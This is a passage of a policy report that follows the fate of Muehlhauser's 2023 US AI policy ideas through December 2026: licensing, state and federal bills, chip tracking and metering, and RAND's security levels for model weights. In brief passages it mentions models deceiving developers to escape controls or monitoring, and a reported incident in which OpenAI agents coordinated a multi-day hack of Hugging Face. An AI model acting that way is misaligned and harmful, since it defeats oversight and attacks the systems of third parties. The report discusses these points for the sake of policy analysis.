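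This freedom depends more on how many other donors an organization has than on how established its host is. CSET was part of a university more than two centuries old, yet almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy.

If Open Philanthropy stopped its funding, RAND would survive, but its training program and technology center might not. Horizon has unusually large reserves for an organization of its age. Granted AI puts its total assets at $20 million, enough for almost four years at its latest recorded rate of spending if it can use all of them freely. Its fellows may also keep working in policy after its money runs out. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. IAPS has less protection, because its two-year grant runs only until about April 2027.

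The demand that had drawn Open Philanthropy into Washington weakened well before then. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. The Senate's forums had led to no meaningful legislation, and an organized lobby now opposed safety rules. He had not predicted how strong the opposition would be, and he wondered whether avoidable mistakes by safety advocates had contributed to it. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to IAPS the next month. A think tank with two years of salaries funded can keep working on proposals while Congress focuses on other issues, which is harder for a campaign built for a single bill.

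## Twelve ideas for US AI policy in 2023 and what became of them

Muehlhauser posted *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on April 17, 2023, as a set of personal guesses. He included a policy if he thought it would reduce existential risk from AI "in expectation", the same test he used in his 2020 arithmetic, but he gave no probabilities for any of the twelve.

He wrote that none of the ideas was original or had received enough scrutiny, that he knew of none detailed enough to implement immediately, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He explained little of his reasoning and said the post shouldn't convince anyone. But he also linked to a form for readers with skills, contacts or money who wanted to develop the ideas or advocate for them.

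The next day, he added that he thought the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

In a footnote, he discusses the ideas he left out on purpose. He omitted export controls on chips, which the government had already imposed in October 2022 and which he thought had both pros and cons. He omitted a national research cloud because he expected it to speed up AI and let more people train dangerously large models. He also omitted laws that would only slow AI down, such as one denying developers a "fair use" defense when they train on copyrighted text. He cared more about being able to slow AI during a later, more dangerous period than about slowing it in 2023. That helps explain why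 so many of the twelve ideas deal with chips and licenses, which would give a government that ability.

### Chips and data centers

Governments can control chips more easily than other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Three of the twelve ideas rely on this.

One idea was to require security features on the most advanced chips. These could show regulators how a chip is being used without exposing the owner's trade secrets. They could also limit how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, making it harder to combine thousands of them to train a large model. In an emergency, they might let someone shut the chip down remotely. Manufacturers could add some features to existing chips through software updates, but features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with.

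Muehlhauser also wanted the government to track advanced chips and require a license to bring large numbers of them together. Otherwise, a developer could avoid other rules by training a model on chips the government didn't know about.

The remaining hardware idea was a way to quickly shut down large computing clusters and training runs. His example was a power switch with no network connection, so hackers could not reach it. As far as he knew, most data centers had no such switch, and not having one had made a fire at a Strasbourg data center worse.

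### Models and their developers

Muehlhauser proposed export controls on AI models rather than chips. They would apply to every country and cover models above some threshold, such as those trained with more computing than $1 billion could buy in 2023. He also proposed restricting some access to models over the internet, because a user can collect a large model's answers and use them to train a smaller model to perform similarly.

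Better algorithms let developers stay under a fixed threshold, but cheaper computing has the opposite effect. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2023 would cost $250 million in 2027, and the rule would cover many more developers.

The main rule for developers would require a license to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Through licensing, the government would learn who was building these models and have more control over their spread. Muehlhauser thought that without licensing it would be hard to apply other rules, such as strict protection against theft, including during training, and strict safety tests, done partly by an independent auditor.

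Developers would also have to report certain incidents, as airlines do. A regulator could keep many of the reports confidential, so that companies would have less to lose by admitting a close call. Finally, he wanted clearer liability for physical and financial harm, including harm from careless security. He thought a new framework should deal in particular with models that carry out actions, where it may be unclear who is responsible.

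### Research and cooperation

Two of the ideas were for the government to fund research, which would restrict nobody. One was for research on defending computer systems against theft, and the other was for research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation. Muehlhauser warned that a vague safety research program could backfire by advancing AI's abilities faster than the methods for controlling them. He was less worried about defensive security, where he thought even the broadest program would help.

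The last idea was an antitrust safe harbor, which would legally protect competitors that work together on safety and security. It would have to be narrow because companies can also use cooperation to fix prices or keep out rivals.

### The argument over licensing

Licensing was the most disputed idea on the list. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for it three months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licenses.

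The economist Tyler Cowen had already responded to Muehlhauser in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen accepted that approval rules need not stop progress, since new iPhones also need regulators' approval. But he didn't know how strict the AI rules would be or who would decide. This is a serious problem, because nobody in 2023 had a test that could show a frontier model to be safe, so officials would have had to approve or refuse models without good evidence.

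Cowen also asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban all open-source AI, and warned that controls would drive activity underground. The license would not have applied to smaller open models. Cowen had a point about frontier models, though, because a developer can't control the export of a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download. His complaint that chip features would create "a complete surveillance society" is weaker, because the proposal covered only the most advanced chips, which few people have at home. A later government could, however, lower the threshold.

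Another objection, which Deborah Raji had raised in Politico, is that licenses protect the largest companies. If a license costs $10 million in staff and testing, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Open Philanthropy's reply, that the rules would spare small companies, holds only if the threshold stays well above what those companies spend. It probably didn't help that OpenAI was openly calling for licenses in 2023, as described in *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

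Muehlhauser worried in 2020 that American regulation might help less careful countries. In a 2023 footnote, he suggested that the United States could act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with the 2022 chip controls. That might work with allies, but it is much less convincing for China, which would have to be persuaded to restrain its own developers or be held back by a lack of chips.

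Some people who want more oversight prefer to start with something milder than a license. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) set out LawAI's strategy of preparing the government before restricting developers, and wrote that making AI safer need not slow it down. A government can learn a good deal from registration and reports, but neither prevents a dangerous release.

Giving officials the power to halt a particular model is a compromise. When the regulator is slow, a license requirement makes the developer wait for a decision, while a power to halt alone lets the developer go ahead and leaves the public bearing the risk. The choice between them depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether officials would recognize the danger in time.

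### California's turn to disclosure

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess risks, adopt reasonable safeguards, submit to outside audits and be able to shut down their models. It would also have forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Partly because of that controversy, later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15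 days.

SB 53 is the closest any part of Muehlhauser's list has come to a working law, but it is much weaker on testing and security than he wanted. It sets no specific standard for either, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A lot depends on how officials apply the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report, that California's choices in applying it would affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

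New York has also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with a 2026 federal draft. Under the draft, an incident could be reportable even if it caused no harm, which would suit Muehlhauser's aim of learning from close calls. But the draft, unlike the state laws, left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which bear directly on the risk he was most worried about.

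### Open Philanthropy's goals in late 2025

By October 2025, Open Philanthropy had a shorter and milder list. In a job notice for policy advisers, Open Philanthropy gave four goals that their work might initially focus on:

- more transparency about what frontier systems can do;
- security standards for those systems;
- evaluations of their risks to national security;
- government and other institutions better able to anticipate and deal with security risks.

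The two lists aren't strictly comparable, because the twelve ideas were one man's guesses, not the organization's policy, and a job notice wouldn't normally contain a full agenda. Still, the emphasis has clearly changed. The notice leaves out chip features, shutdown switches, liability, the antitrust safe harbor, export controls on models, and licenses for developers and clusters. Mandatory testing by an independent auditor has become "evaluating" for national security risks, and it's unclear from the notice whether developers would have to take part. Protection against theft has become security standards, which could be voluntary. Incident reporting might fit under transparency, though the notice covers only the abilities of AI systems under that heading.

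Institutional capacity is the one new goal, and a sensible one. Most of the 2023 ideas required a regulator that could judge a test or inspect a cluster, and the government had few people who could do either.

Open Philanthropy didn't explain the differences. Politics is the most likely reason, since an organized lobby now opposed safety rules and the notice asked for people committed to bipartisan work. The differences also fit a broader move that CSIS describes, from talk of licensing in 2023 toward an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

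Coefficient Giving still sought research on the stronger ideas. Its call for proposals invited work on compute governance, incident reporting and third-party audits, as well as the legal questions of liability and antitrust. Berger and Oehlsen also listed SB 53 and the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act among examples of work they valued, some of which the organization had funded. They described both as proposals to require large developers to follow certain safety and security practices, which goes beyond transparency.

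### Washington returns to stronger rules, 2026

The milder goals soon looked modest. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces a shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Until then, the White House had spent months dismissing safety concerns and trying to block state safety laws.

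On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they see the standards. Muehlhauser had wanted auditors who met set criteria. A company that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

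Congress has produced many proposals but no law. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A year later, they were still pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Mark Warner explained such delays by saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator John Kennedy's bill would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems.

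*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the **FRONTIER** Act on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its oversight rules came from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The original bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety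 standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the revision.

**MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the closest to Muehlhauser's license. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Muehlhauser's license would have applied earlier, before development, which matters if someone could steal the model or it could do harm inside the company before its release. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave testing to independent organizations.

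**SAFE AI** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the inputs to their development. This is very close to the future power to slow AI that Muehlhauser wanted in 2023.

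SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she stressed its clear rules, outside checks and room for state safeguards. The sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on December 2. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

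Liability remains unsettled beyond SAFE AI. Trahan has separately drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). In contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in 2025 to shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

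The chip ideas have been less prominent because all three main bills are built around evaluating models. Security features could also hurt American chipmakers' sales, since buyers may prefer a foreign chip if they think the US government can switch off an American one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

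The case for tracking chips, which under Muehlhauser's proposal would have given the government its own count, has become easier to make. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had been unaware of chips being diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there.

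In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule similar to the proposed model export controls. It required licenses to export advanced chips and some model weights to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Antitrust became an urgent question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies'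 leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The lawsuit gives companies a reason to want legal protection, whether or not it succeeds. But most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct, though it can't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

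Muehlhauser's safe harbor was for work on safety and security, such as sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test. An agreement to release models more slowly would limit what customers can buy, so a narrow safe harbor might not cover it. If the government set the pace, as SAFE AI would allow, the companies would need an agreement less.

Congress has shown more interest in the easier part of the problem. A bipartisan bill from July would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. One of those threats is distillation, or copying a model through its answers, which worried Muehlhauser in 2023. The draft Great American AI Act would also protect the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust claims,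 according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### Where each idea stands

| Idea from 2023 | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Trump administration rescinded the 2025 rule on model weights | Freethink |
| Security features on chips | Still contested; China has objected to alleged "backdoors" | CSIS |
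| Chip tracking and cluster licenses | Outside the main bills' shared structure; SAFE AI could limit development inputs | Hashim and colleagues |
| License to develop frontier models | MONITOR would require approval before release | Hashim and colleagues |
| Information security requirements | State bills, including SB 53, turned to published security measures | Carnegie Endowment |
| Testing and independent audits | Voluntary auditors due by December 31; evaluations in all three bills | Reuters; Hashim and colleagues |
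| Funding for safety research | Open Philanthropy opened its own $40 million call for technical research | Berger and Oehlsen |
| Funding for defensive security research | Great American AI Act draft includes studies of model-weight security | American Action Forum |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Proposed for security threats; broader waiver disputed | Office of Senator Adam Schiff; Associated Press |
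| Incident reporting | Enacted in California and New York | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Developer liability | Proposed in SAFE AI and in Trahan's separate draft | Hashim and colleagues; Wu |
| Rapid shutdown | Kennedy's planned bill; emergency halt orders in SAFE AI | Stanciuc; Hashim and colleagues |

The Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop a training run, but someone at the data center would still need a quick and reliable way to stop it.

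The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even if SAFE AI became law in March 2027 with its present timetable, most of its rules would not take effect until September 2028.

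## Research on chips, computing power and the security of AI models

A license for frontier models has to specify which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties partly according to the number of calculations used to train a model, and the United States used a similar threshold for reporting until January 2025. Both relied on developers to report the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check it, and reviewed 20 mechanisms that could help.

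A policy funder has a reason to pay for technical work that makes governance measures more effective or feasible, or that answers technical questions behind a decision. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals asked for this kind of work under the name "technical AI governance". Its examples included cybersecurity for model weights and compute governance, which means steering AI development through the chips and data centers it needs.

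Chips are physical goods from a few makers, which is why Muehlhauser had based three of his twelve ideas on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave further reasons to regulate AI through chips. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Officials can also count chips and measure their computing power. Several of the 19 authors worked at GovAI or the Institute for Law & AI, both Open Philanthropy grantees, though the lead author worked at OpenAI. Another author, Julian Hazell, announced Open Philanthropy's call for proposals five months after the paper came out.

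These rules fail if someone can steal the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) to run it. At that price, a thief who spent $1 million on computing could generate at least 200 billion tokens without paying for any training. The thief would still need chips, but far fewer than the developer did.

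### The chip supply chain and smuggling

Saif Khan wrote some of the early CSET chip studies that Muehlhauser had found helpful. Sastry and colleagues later cited Khan and a co-author, Alexander Mann, on how much specialized chips improve the efficiency and performance of AI systems. A developer without the best chips can use more of the older ones, but then has to pay for the extra hardware and electricity.

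The supply chain for advanced chips is so concentrated that a government could apply rules on AI through a few companies, without monitoring every programmer. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation, according to Ansari. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominated this production. The factories that make the most advanced chips also need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

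Export controls use this advantage when a chip is sold, but the chip can change hands afterward. Ansari notes that with the controls alone, officials cannot check who is using a chip, detect its diversion through another country or stop a restricted company from renting it over the internet. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report.

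On November 16, the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to close an AI chip loophole. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. A tighter rule makes more diversion illegal, but officials still have to find the chips. They can already use customs records to identify suspicious trade routes, but not to locate a particular chip.

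### How a chip could report its location

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip's response time can prove that it is near a known place. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

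Suppose an exporter has a license to sell a chip to a data center in Singapore. If the chip answers a server there within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem nearer only if another machine answers for it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the main danger is therefore that someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a machine near the server.

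Asher Brass and Onni Aarne worked out the method in detail for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Open Philanthropy funds. They estimated that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has a protected area that could run the software. Ansari therefore considers the software version achievable in the near term, but thinks a version with strong protection against tampering needs more research.

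Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, which is separate from the three main AI bills. The act, introduced in May 2025, would verify the location of advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

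Both sides have money at stake. Chipmakers fear losing exports, while three firms that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik. Foster's account and the cost estimate both suggest that the basic method is feasible, but they don't show that it would stop a determined smuggler.

The bill may not require the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" inspections, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a scheduled visit. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by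 sending inspectors at short notice.

In July, lawmakers moved to add this bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

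### How a chip could report its work

A location check can't show what a chip is doing. A Chinese company could rent a chip that never leaves Singapore, and an American company could use properly licensed chips for a training run it hasn't reported. Ordinary inspections don't help much either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace of which computations had taken place.

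Cloud companies can already learn something about their customers' computing from power use, network traffic and billing records. In one test, software used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in that test were not trying to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic test against customers who were.

A more reliable method would be to build a meter into the chip. Ansari describes three designs:

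- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its calculations and data transfers, so this is the cheapest option. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner who wants to cheat could probably alter them.
- **Many small locks.** Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip would each allow a limited amount of work and then require a new license. If there were 10,000 circuits with 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.
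- **A separate guard.** A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If someone broke in, it could erase its secrets or disable the chip permanently.

The last and most flexible design is the subject of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes that the guard could verify or limit a chip's approximate location and the total computing that went into a model. Two countries that didn't trust each other could each confirm that the other was keeping to an agreement without seeing its models.

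Nobody has shown a working version of this meter. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that getting them into enough chips would take another four years. Even if the work had started in 2026, the system would be ready in about 2031 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2034. The protected area on the H100 also works for only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

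The gap is largest for treaties between rivals, which most need a reliable meter. A government might accept a simple counter from a domestic company that it can fine or inspect, but it couldn't rely on one in a country whose intelligence service can study the chip in a laboratory. Ansari argues that a treaty should realistically aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist every attack.

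### RAND's security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* came from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the licensing plan in Washington a year earlier, was one of its six authors. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from ordinary hacking to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

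RAND divided attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each. A company at level 3 should be able to stop attackers in the first three categories.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products and basic good practice |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Industry best practice throughout the company, with outside reviews |
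| 3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees | Tightly limited access to the weights and two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Critical protections built into hardware and four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network except in production use, with eight independent layers |

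RAND made eight urgent recommendations and thought companies could carry out most of them within about a year. It said companies should write a security plan focused on theft of model weights, keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and make them harder to copy through the systems that use them. It also recommended guarding against disloyal employees, having several layers of defense, and hiring skilled outsiders to test those defenses. The last recommendation, which RAND considered the hardest, was to use confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is using it.

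Level 5 was impossible in 2024. RAND thought that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and would probably need help from national security agencies. One such measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, while an answer to a user is tiny. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a single terabyte. Some of the experts thought that the limit would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought that it would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

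They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, but others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. On the higher levels, some believed the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of such opinions, so the upper levels are educated guesses about systems nobody had built.

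The levels are still useful for policy because they give officials and companies a common vocabulary. A legislator can ask whether a company could stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, which is less open to dispute than a legal requirement for "strong security". California's SB 53 has no such standard. RAND left others to decide which models need which level, and warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

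RAND credited the report's funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. It thanked Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief executive, among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy, and one of the report's two peer reviewers worked at CNAS, another grantee. Although people with ties to Open Philanthropy were involved, many of the experts worked for companies that would have to pay to carry out the recommendations, which makes their support for several of the recommendations more persuasive.

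RAND extended the framework in July 2026 to the ideas behind the models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a company can't lock up a technique the way it can lock up weights, because an employee could describe the technique in a short conversation. Their main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would make research much harder and might drive good researchers away.

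### The rest of the security portfolio

Coefficient Giving described its security work in a spring 2026 hiring notice for a specialist to make these grants. Besides protecting weights and research ideas, the work covers sabotage, training data, secure access for outside auditors and the security of tools that might verify a treaty. The notice lists five past recipients or projects: the Meselson Center; Heron, which tries to build the field of AI security; and the benchmarks Cybench, CVEbench and BountyBench.

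A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. These three measure how capable AI systems are at cybersecurity, which affects how well a company has to protect its models. RAND's scale is based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. If a cheap AI model can do what only an intelligence agency's staff could do in 2024, a company that was safe from criminals may no longer be. AI systems can also carry out attacks themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

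A developer can also use the benchmarks to make a model better at attacking. Publishing them makes sense if defenders and regulators learn more from the results than attackers do, which is likely but hard to prove.

Coefficient Giving did not list the amounts of these security grants in the notice. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building combined, but did not state how much was for security.

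### Epoch AI and public data

Much of this work depends on figures that companies have little reason to publish, such as how much computing power it took to train a model or how many chips a data center holds. An investment firm might pay for such data but would want to keep it private. Once the data is public, any number of officials, journalists and researchers can use it at no extra cost. Economists call data like this a public good, and private buyers usually pay for too little of it.

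Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, collects and publishes such data. Open Philanthropy first funded it in June 2022, with $1,960,000 (Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*). In 2026, Coefficient Giving renewed the support with $68 million over three years, on the recommendation of Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser. Coefficient Giving says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on benchmarks and data and starting programs on the economics of AI.

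Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $25.1 million from the same donor between June 2022 and July 2026, so the $68 million renewal is about 2.7 times all the earlier grants combined. It also lists a payment of $22,732,096 in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the renewal and probably the first year's share. The earlier grants included $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, which should help show whether large computing projects are as hard to hide as advocates of compute governance believe.

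Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It might estimate how many developers a computing threshold would cover, but it wouldn't advise Congress where to set one. This restraint makes its figures more useful to people who disagree about regulation. Its staff are divided on whether faster AI progress would be good for the world.

Epoch's financial ties could compromise its independence. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 95% of the donations with stated amounts on Epoch's list. Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies whose products it measures, and it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses these ties and seeks full editorial control when it chooses partners. Readers can also check much of its public data themselves, which is a better safeguard than they have with a private consultant.

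### Efficiency, privacy and Chinese chips

Better algorithms can make a computing threshold obsolete, as MIT's research on computing trends also suggests. Ansari lists several other ways to get around a threshold. A developer can start from an existing model, train a small model on a large one's answers, or use more computing power when the model answers a question instead of during training. Startups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on computers spread across continents. Those models are small compared with frontier models, but the method could eventually make large data centers less necessary.

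Raising a compute threshold doesn't help for long. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and some researchers have recommended a limit ten times higher. The computing power used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months.

Thresholds can still serve the narrower purpose of helping regulators decide where to look first, because new and possibly dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models built with the most computing power. A threshold can't keep those abilities rare once models built with less have them too. Regulators should therefore use computing power to decide which models to test, and base any restrictions on the results.

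The threat to privacy depends heavily on the design. A location check accurate to several hundred kilometers reveals little about a data center whose address is already public, but a meter that recorded customers' data would be far more intrusive. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and non-AI chips, and developing methods that reveal as little as possible. They also warn that control over computing could concentrate power. This is the harder problem, because a government that can switch off every advanced chip can use that power against its rivals and critics. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could switch off chips, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

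Export controls may also help the Chinese chip industry, which they are meant to hold back. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, Chinese chipmakers gain customers they might not otherwise have had, and they use the revenue to develop better chips. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute governance.

American chips still seem to be in demand in China. If the smuggling charges of March 2026 are true, people took serious legal risks to get American hardware there, which would make little sense if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Haydn Belfield, a main author of the 2024 paper on computing power, has judged the controls "mostly successful" at curbing the spread of the most advanced chips, according to Ansari. Neither point shows how far Chinese chipmaking would have come without the controls. China was trying to build its own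 chip industry before 2022, so the controls probably account for only part of its effort.

Competition from China could also weaken hardware mechanisms. Ansari warns that these mechanisms depend on a few companies dominating advanced chipmaking, and that the time left to use this advantage is shrinking. If a Chinese company can offer competitive chips by the early 2030s, buyers who distrust meters on American chips could stop needing those chips just as the meters arrive.

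## Grants in the United Kingdom, the European Union, international bodies and China

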